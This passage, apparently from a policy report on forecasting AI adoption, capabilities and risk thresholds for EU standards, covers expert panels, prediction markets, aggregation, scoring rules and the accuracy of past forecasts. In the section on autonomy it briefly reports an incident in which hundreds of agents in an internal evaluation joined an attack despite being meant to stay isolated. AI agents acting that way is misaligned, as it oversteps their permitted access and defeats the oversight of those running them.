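| 20% | 8.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 12% | 35% |
| 100% | 9.0% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasts differ by half a percentage point after seven months and by 31 points after three years. More early data would do little to distinguish the curves, because they are almost identical until adoption approaches the lowest ceiling. The US Census Bureau has since broadened its survey question, so its later figures can't show which curve was best.

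Forecasters can instead look for evidence of the ceiling in surveys of firms' plans and in the spread of earlier technologies. In this case, the firms expected 6.6% adoption by early autumn 2024, well below all three curves. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, and faster than the computer or the internet overall. The comparison is imperfect because people had to buy a computer, whereas a chatbot runs on devices they already own. A committee can use a fitted curve for the next year, but for later years it should ask forecasters to assign a probability to each ceiling.

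The EU already expects providers to make such forecasts. A recital of its Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they should consider "the extrapolation of current adoption rates" when identifying systemic risks, but it gives no method or period. The table suggests that a provider could make almost any three-year forecast look reasonable by its choice of ceiling, so an authority should ask which ceiling the provider chose and why.

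User numbers are also among the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, by which the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Other criteria include the number of registered end-users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

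The figure of 10,000 is fixed while the market grows, so it has the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold. A large provider could exceed it on the day it releases a model to existing customers. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and the Commission adjusts the number when the population changes substantially. A similar share-based threshold for AI would stay meaningful for longer. Neither kind of threshold works well for open weights, because people can download a model without registering with its developer.

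### Autonomy, including before release

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools. A company can make the same model much more dangerous by giving it passwords, internet access or permission to act without approval. There is no agreed measure of this exposure. A committee could count how many agents run at once, what systems they can change, and how long they work before a person checks the result.

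Measures of agents' success at work are only a partial substitute for data on deployment. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks show how useful the agents had become inside the company, and so why staff might delegate more to them, but not what the agents had permission to do.

User numbers are not enough for a deployment threshold, because they exclude agents that a developer runs internally. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

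The Code requires providers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Providers can define these points by user access, the computing power used to run the model, or "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions a model has. A committee could turn this into a threshold by requiring a new assessment before a company lets more than a stated number of agents act on outside systems without human approval. To choose the number, the committee would need to forecast how many agents companies will run when the standard applies. Outsiders can't see how many agents a company runs, so companies would have to report the numbers before anyone could make or check the forecast.

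## Forecasts from expert panels, surveys and prediction platforms

Where there is no trend to extrapolate, as with AI-assisted epidemics, a committee has to ask people what they expect. The answers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded, and the committee has to decide how to combine them.

### Surveys and standing panels

The simplest method is to send many specialists a questionnaire. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round was sent to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 replied. Respondents to one question estimated when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would reach 50%. Their combined answer was 2042, five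 years earlier than in the 2023 round.

A survey requires little effort from each participant and captures the range of opinion in a field, but its results can take a long time to appear. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find participants.

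Forecast dates can differ by years depending on who is asked. At about the same time, the 421 people who forecast benchmark scores for 2025 were asked a nearly identical question about HLMI. Half of them expected it by 2030, according to Epoch AI. They had volunteered for the survey, and most had five years' experience in AI or less. The two medians are twelve years apart, and the difference in definitions explains almost none of that gap.

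The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters every month, so the organisers can tell whether forecasts changed because members changed their minds or because different people answered. Taking part requires more effort than answering a one-off survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words in total to explain their forecasts.

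Question wording can still make panel forecasts easy to misread. LEAP has asked what share of its own members will later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. A reply of 25% predicts that a quarter of members will choose it, not that rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error of this kind, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

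### Platforms and markets

On an open platform such as Metaculus, anyone can answer a question and change the answer at any time, and the platform scores everyone when the question resolves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that platforms react to news faster than annual surveys. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and people checked it. But participants choose which questions to answer, so a question about one laboratory procedure may attract few forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes platforms for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions.

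A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which encourages them to be careful, but they have little reason to correct the price of a contract on a distant event. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years and the market price implies 5%. A trader who bets against it pays 95 cents for a contract that will be worth 99 cents on average in ten years, a return of about 0.4% a year, which is less than most savings accounts pay. Markets are also awkward for conditional questions because they have to refund everyone if the condition is never met.

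### Structured elicitation

In structured elicitation, an organiser controls how participants see each other's views. In the Delphi method, one form of this, experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. Researchers at MIT ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But experts may move their answers toward the middle of the group's without learning anything, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy.

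The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In the first round, each participant gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a degree of confidence that the range contains the truth. The group then compares answers and discusses the evidence and the meaning of the question. The facilitator averages the second-round estimates, so participants don't have to agree. The method needs a skilled facilitator and suits small groups, so a committee can use it for only a few questions.

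Roger Cooke's method weights experts by performance. Besides answering the real questions, the experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The organiser calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least as badly. Each expert's weight is based on this probability multiplied by a score for how narrow their ranges are.

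The resulting weights can be extreme. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions with equally narrow ranges, and the true values they miss fall above their ranges as often as below. If one expert misses twice and the other six times, their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.0018, and the first gets about 460 times the weight of the second. This weighting protects a committee from confident experts who are often wrong, but ten questions are little evidence for ignoring someone. The seed questions also have to resemble the real one, and skill at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores may not indicate skill at estimating the probability of an epidemic.

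### Combining the answers

Three forecasters put the chance that a model will cross a threshold before a standard appears at 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. A third way to combine the forecasts uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.236, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.236/1.236, or about 19%.

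The choice of method hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for rare events. If the three answers are 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%, the mean is 3.4%, while the other two methods both give about 0.3%. With a limit of 1%, the model would fail if the mean were used and pass under either of the other methods.

- **The mean** suits a committee that thinks any one of the forecasters could be right and can't tell which. It preserves a minority's warning, but one careless or strategic answer can dominate it.
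- **The median** suits a large panel, in which some people will misread the question. Metaculus uses it for yes-or-no questions. In the first example it would stay at 20% even if the most worried forecaster moved from 50% to 99%.
- **The geometric mean of odds** suits a few careful forecasters with different evidence, because it takes full account of the difference between 1% and 0.01%. A single answer of zero drags the result to zero, so the organiser has to set a minimum.

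When forecasts concern a severe harm, a committee should look at the mean as well as the median, and find out why they differ before relying on either.

Combining forecasts of dates needs more care, because the timing rule may use a 10th percentile. Suppose one forecaster expects a model to cross the threshold between months 6 and 26, and another expects it between months 40 and 120, with every month in each range equally likely. Their 10th percentiles are month 8 and month 48. The average is month 28, but the first forecaster is certain that a model will have crossed by month 26.

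Averaging the two probabilities at each date is safer. Statisticians call this a mixture, and Metaculus uses it for numerical questions. The pooled probability then reaches 10% in month 10. A committee that averaged the percentiles instead would act 18 months later.

Even the mixture obscures the forecasters' disagreement, because its median could be any month from 26 to 40, a period in which neither expects a crossing. A committee should therefore collect each participant's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with reasons, and publish them next to the pooled curve.

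### Trees of conditional questions

Many outcomes that matter to a committee are too far off for anyone to check the forecast in time. A conditional tree links such an outcome to events that will resolve sooner. The invented example below is about the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2035.

| A model passes a named test by 2028 | Criminals are known to use such a model by 2030 | Chance of this branch | Chance of a major attack |
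|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 4% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 13% |
| No | No | 54% | 3% |

Multiplying the figures in each row and adding the results gives 7.2%. If forecasters who supplied these figures also put the overall chance at 15%, their estimates are inconsistent, and the facilitator can ask them to find the mistake.

In the tree, a pass in 2028 raises the estimate to 12% and a failure lowers it to 4%. But if no criminal use follows a pass, the estimate falls back to 4%, so criminal use is the more important indicator, although evidence of it may come two years later.

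The institute behind LEAP tested this method in 2024 by building trees from interviews with 24 AI experts and superforecasters. Questions from the trees that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative about the risk of human extinction from AI as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Only eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities for that comparison.

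Conditional forecasts can mislead a committee about the effect of its decision. Forecasters might think a major attack more likely if the EU adopts a strict cyber threshold than if it doesn't, because they expect the EU to act only after signs of danger. To isolate the threshold's effect, they would also have to make separate forecasts for different states of the world before the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than a panel could reasonably estimate.

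### Specialists and generalists

Specialists know things that are hard to look up, such as which benchmark has faulty questions or why a laboratory step usually fails. Skilled generalists are practiced at estimating probabilities and tend to start from how often similar events have happened. Starting there usually helps, but Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that in AI it works less well than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. Specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial with novices.

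In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and domain experts together for a tournament lasting several months and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The groups did not converge on the long-range questions. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median expert put it at 3%.

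A smaller project looked more closely for the source of such disagreements. It brought together 11 people worried about AI, all of them domain experts, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After long discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had changed its estimate much. The project also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might narrow the gap. The answer to one of the best could be expected to close only about 5% of it.

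A committee should therefore include both kinds of forecaster and not expect discussion to produce a single number. Discussion is still useful because it can reveal that people have read the question differently, as SaferAI's experts did over whether a model "can solve" a puzzle. The committee can then rewrite the question.

### Forecasts a committee could use now

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about METR's time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

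| | Longest horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' two answers together imply that growth will slow sharply. The horizon would double every seven months as it rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, then every 34 months as it rises to eight hours by mid-2030. The experts may have had grounds to expect this slowdown, but a committee should read their reasons before planning around 2030. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated, the horizon would go from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in about six months.

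Forecasts of general AI vary far more, and much of the variation comes from differing definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said general AI already exists.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
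| The same survey | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | The platform's own criteria, easier to meet than many definitions | About 2033 |

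The forecasts in the first two rows are 56 years apart, though they ought to agree because an occupation consists of tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap is much smaller at a lower probability. In the 2023 round, the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, but the dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart. The question's wording therefore matters less to a committee planning for a threshold to be crossed early than to one that looks only at medians.

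LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

None of these dates should be used to set a cyber or biology threshold because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a model could be dangerous in one field before it meets any definition of general AI.

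LEAP's narrower forecasts are more useful. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A committee could use these two figures as baselines for a cyber risk model. The experts also give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would affect any forecast based on release dates.

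LEAP and the MIT study seem to contradict each other on major harm. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that the event comes by 2031 if it happens. Together, these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. In the MIT study, 18 separate risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85%.

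The MIT study's total is higher partly because it also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question left out. Asking about 24 risks one at a time may also have raised the total. LEAP's question is better for a committee that wants to limit deaths or financial losses, because people could later check the answer.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Such systems typically combine language models with software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and pools several forecasts.

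The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, so direct comparisons with top forecasters are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters, though it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points a question in Metaculus's summer comparison, a difference well within chance. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, finishing 12 points behind, so larger teams are not always more accurate.

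Those contests used mostly short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten lists conditional forecasts, causal forecasts, long-range forecasts and forecasts of AI progress as unsolved problems for AI systems. These systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. A capability threshold written for 2030 involves a long-range conditional forecast about AI, so a system's success in the Metaculus Cup is little reason to trust its answer. Systems built on the same few language models may also share errors, so a committee shouldn't treat their forecasts as independent.

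The clearest advantages of automated forecasting systems are cost and speed. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A committee could have a system repeat every question after each major model release, and reconvene its panel when an answer changes by more than a set amount. It could also test several wordings of a question on a system before sending one to the panel. If a small change in a definition moves the forecast date by years, the committee should settle the definition first. A system could also fill in the hundreds of branches of a large conditional tree, and people could check the most important ones.

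AI can also help people make their own forecasts. *AI-augmented predictions* tested this with 991 participants, who answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the advanced assistants was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, yet it also helped. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having to weigh another estimate, and a committee can also get that benefit by having its members read each other's forecasts.

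## Checking whether forecasts were accurate

A committee may have forecasts from expert panels, trend lines and automated systems that give different dates. The obvious way to choose among them is by past accuracy. To measure it, the committee needs a scoring rule, enough resolved questions to tell skill from luck, and a simple forecasting method as a baseline. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, while some scenarios and some forecasts of AI's wider effects have overestimated the pace of change.

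### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. The invented forecast about European standards gave a 35% chance to an event that didn't happen, so it scores 0.35², or 0.12. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 90% would have scored 0.81. Organisers average the scores over many questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported averages of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model at the time. A forecaster who gave 72% to the correct answer every time would score about 0.08, and one who gave 68% about 0.10.

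Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so exaggeration and excessive caution both make it worse. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome).

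The 35% forecast gave 65% to the actual outcome, so its log score is 0.43. Brier and log scores differ most after a surprise. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* An imaginary forecaster who gave it 0.1% would have almost the same Brier score as they did (1.00 versus 0.95) but a much worse log score (6.9 versus 3.8).

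A committee that wants forecasts of rare, severe harm should prefer the log score, because the committee has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 40. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so the organiser should set a minimum probability in advance.

### Scoring a date

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution for a crossing date with the actual date y:

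CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the crossing comes by month x, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 before the crossing and 1 afterwards. The score is in months, and for a forecast of a single date it equals the absolute error. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly over months 10 to 30, and another is certain of month 20. If the crossing comes in month 20, the first scores 1.7 and the second scores 0. If it comes in month 30, the first scores 6.7 and the second scores 10, so the first forecaster does better because they allowed for a late date.

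Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. For the quantile at level a, with forecast date q and actual date y, it is

a × (y − q) if the crossing comes on or after the forecast date, and
(1 − a) × (q − y) if it comes before.

At the 10th percentile, a is 0.1, so the loss grows by 0.9 for each month the crossing comes before the forecast date and by 0.1 for each month it comes after. The committee in the earlier example weighs the two errors in the same nine-to-one ratio. If it sets its date at a forecaster's 10th percentile, the resulting harm is ten times the quantile loss, where one unit is the harm from setting the date a month too early. Following the forecaster with the lowest average loss would therefore have done the committee the least harm.

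The table applies this to the two groups from that example. Both gave a median of 24 months, but group A's 10th percentile was 20 months and group B's was 11 months.

| Crossing comes in | Loss at the median (both groups) | Loss at the 10th percentile, group A | Loss at the 10th percentile, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 14 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Month 24 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Month 36 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

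Scoring the medians can't distinguish the groups. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can, but it equals twice the quantile loss averaged over every quantile, so it weights late dates as much as early ones. At the 10th percentile, group A's quantile loss is 0.9 lower than the other group's whenever the crossing comes after month 20, but 5.1 higher if it comes in month 14. Group A would need almost six late crossings to make up for one early crossing, so a committee with two or three resolved questions could easily pick the wrong group.

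### How much data calibration needs

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, one threshold in ten should be crossed before its forecast 10th-percentile date. A committee can check this once those dates have passed, even if some thresholds have not yet been crossed.

Suppose a panel has forecast when models will cross each of 20 thresholds, and models cross five of them before the panel's 10th-percentile dates. If the forecasts were well calibrated, you would expect about two crossings that early. If the crossings are also independent, five or more would come that early about 4% of the time, so the panel's 10th-percentile dates were probably too late.

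Twenty events are still a weak test. If a panel's "10th percentiles" were really 20th percentiles, it would be understating the chance of an early crossing by half, yet only 37% of such tests would show five or more early crossings. Detecting this error four times in five would take roughly 80 events, and no standards committee has that many capability thresholds.

AI questions are also correlated, because a single new model can cross several thresholds at once. If the 20 questions fall into four groups of five, and all the crossings in a group happen together, five early crossings are a single early event. At least one such event would occur by chance 34% of the time. A committee should therefore count crossings that happen together as one surprise.

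A standards body can learn more from each outcome by recording the percentile of the forecast where it fell. Over many questions, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 0 and 100, the forecaster's intervals are too narrow. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, did this with his own forecasts of two benchmark scores for June 2023. The results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. This is reassuring, but it is only two data points. Steinhardt (2023) says in *AI forecasting two years in* that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

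Predictions without probabilities can't be tested for calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether that 48% hit rate is impressive, as it would be for long shots, or poor, as it would be for near-certainties. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who says 20% every time, when one event in five happens, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a committee which threshold models will cross first.

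### Backtesting a method

A committee can test a forecasting method on past data instead of waiting years for results. It fits the method to data up to some past date, predicts what came next, and compares the errors with those of a naive rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the recent trend continues". The method must not use information that became available after that date. Language models are hard to test this way because their training data may include the outcomes.

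Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a forecasting method on past cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting year, they took the average change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

Their model treats cost as a random walk with a trend, in which each year's shock is permanent. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to

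τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. With m at 5, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 7.2 for one four years ahead, the time the Commission wants a European standard to take. The typical error is the square root of this, so it is about two and a half times as large at four years as at one.

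The real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicted, because years of fast progress tended to come one after another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, and the typical yearly deviation was about as large as the trend. Several AI trends are steeper than that, so a committee should expect wide intervals around them. It should also expect somewhat worse results than Farmer and Lafond's, because they kept only those of 66 technologies whose full records showed significant improvement, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

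METR's time horizons allow a similar but very small test on AI. The table starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and uses each of METR's three doubling times to project the horizon at GPT-6 Astra's release in early September.

| Rule | Forecast for early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (196 days) | 15 hours |
| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 24 hours |
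| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 48 hours |
| **Later result** | **About 40 hours (a working week)** |

The trend fitted to the shortest history gave the most accurate forecast. Farmer and Lafond found instead that errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16. Their result should hold when growth is steady, but AI progress sped up in 2024, which may explain the difference. However, our test checks the forecasts against only one outcome, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. A committee that wanted to choose a fitting window this way would have to repeat the test from many starting dates.

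People often fail to beat naive rules too. So far, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants beat neither the no-change rule nor trend extrapolation, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

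### Benchmark forecasts were mostly too low

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated scores on a video benchmark and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (57% forecast, 68% actual), but overestimated them on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

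Hypermind limited how wide a distribution its users could enter, which may explain part of the error on MMLU but doesn't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software without that limit. The score models reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

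The June 2022 forecast was too low only because of a 50.3% score from a model called Minerva, which its developers published on the day the question resolved. The best score one day earlier was about 7%, which would have made the forecast too high. A committee can avoid this problem by asking when the best score will pass 50%, because publishing a result one day later then changes the error by only one day.

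Forecasters could have given more weight to the possibility of a sudden jump in scores. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Forecasters can estimate how often such jumps happen by looking at similar past benchmarks, but not by fitting a trend line to a few low scores.

Some forecasters improved with practice. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to what Steinhardt and the Metaculus community had expected. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

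In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts forecast AI performance on MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |

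Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the same burst of progress caused all four, they count as roughly one observation, and the odds are less than 3 to 1. The true odds are probably closer to the second figure. The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

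The LEAP panel's forecasts of coding ability were also too low. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, soon after the survey closed GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. The final answer to the survey question will therefore be 33% or higher.

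A reader commented that the problem set contained only 15 hard problems, which limits what this result can show. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. The leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast was equivalent to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, the score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and other quarterly sets may be harder or easier.

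LEAP's median forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were probably too low. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' was 3.4 and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that Claude Mythos Preview had passed the public's median by May. For the experts and superforecasters to be right, the record could grow by no more than about 13% in the rest of the year. The 50% horizon is now about a working week, so the 80% horizon would have to be more than 11 times shorter to stay below 3.5 hours.

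### Mixed results on real-world effects

The 421 people who forecast benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly accurate on most benchmarks but less accurate on other questions. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber risk level from "low" to "medium", and a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy. They gave a 30% chance of a rise from "medium" to "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

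The largest error was in biology, where many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. The biorisk panel that expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 also underestimated AI's capabilities.

Respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI data from August 2024. For the end of 2024, $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the higher starting figure. A committee can prevent an out-of-date baseline more easily than an underestimate of growth.

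But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found a similar pattern in older forecasts, which had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in compute, bibliometric indicators and, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Its author cautions that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results and that some of the measures may have little to do with AI. The compute measure, for example, mostly tracked supercomputers.

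A forecaster who was accurate one year may not be accurate the next. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421, but within weeks of making her January 2026 forecast of time horizons, she called it much too conservative.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence in 2027. In early 2026, a self-assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared the scenario's predictions with events. It calculated the pace of progress on each measure and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

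At that pace, every interval in the scenario takes 1.54 times as long (1/0.65). The scenario placed the transition from automated coding to superintelligence 21 to 33 months after publication. The slower pace moves it to 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted range is later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

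Results varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was at 104% of the predicted pace on one version of the authors' trajectory and 66% on another, which they had published with an error. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall pace to 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. The authors graded their own predictions. Outsiders can check the published spreadsheet, but they cannot check whether the authors would have chosen other measures if the results had been different.

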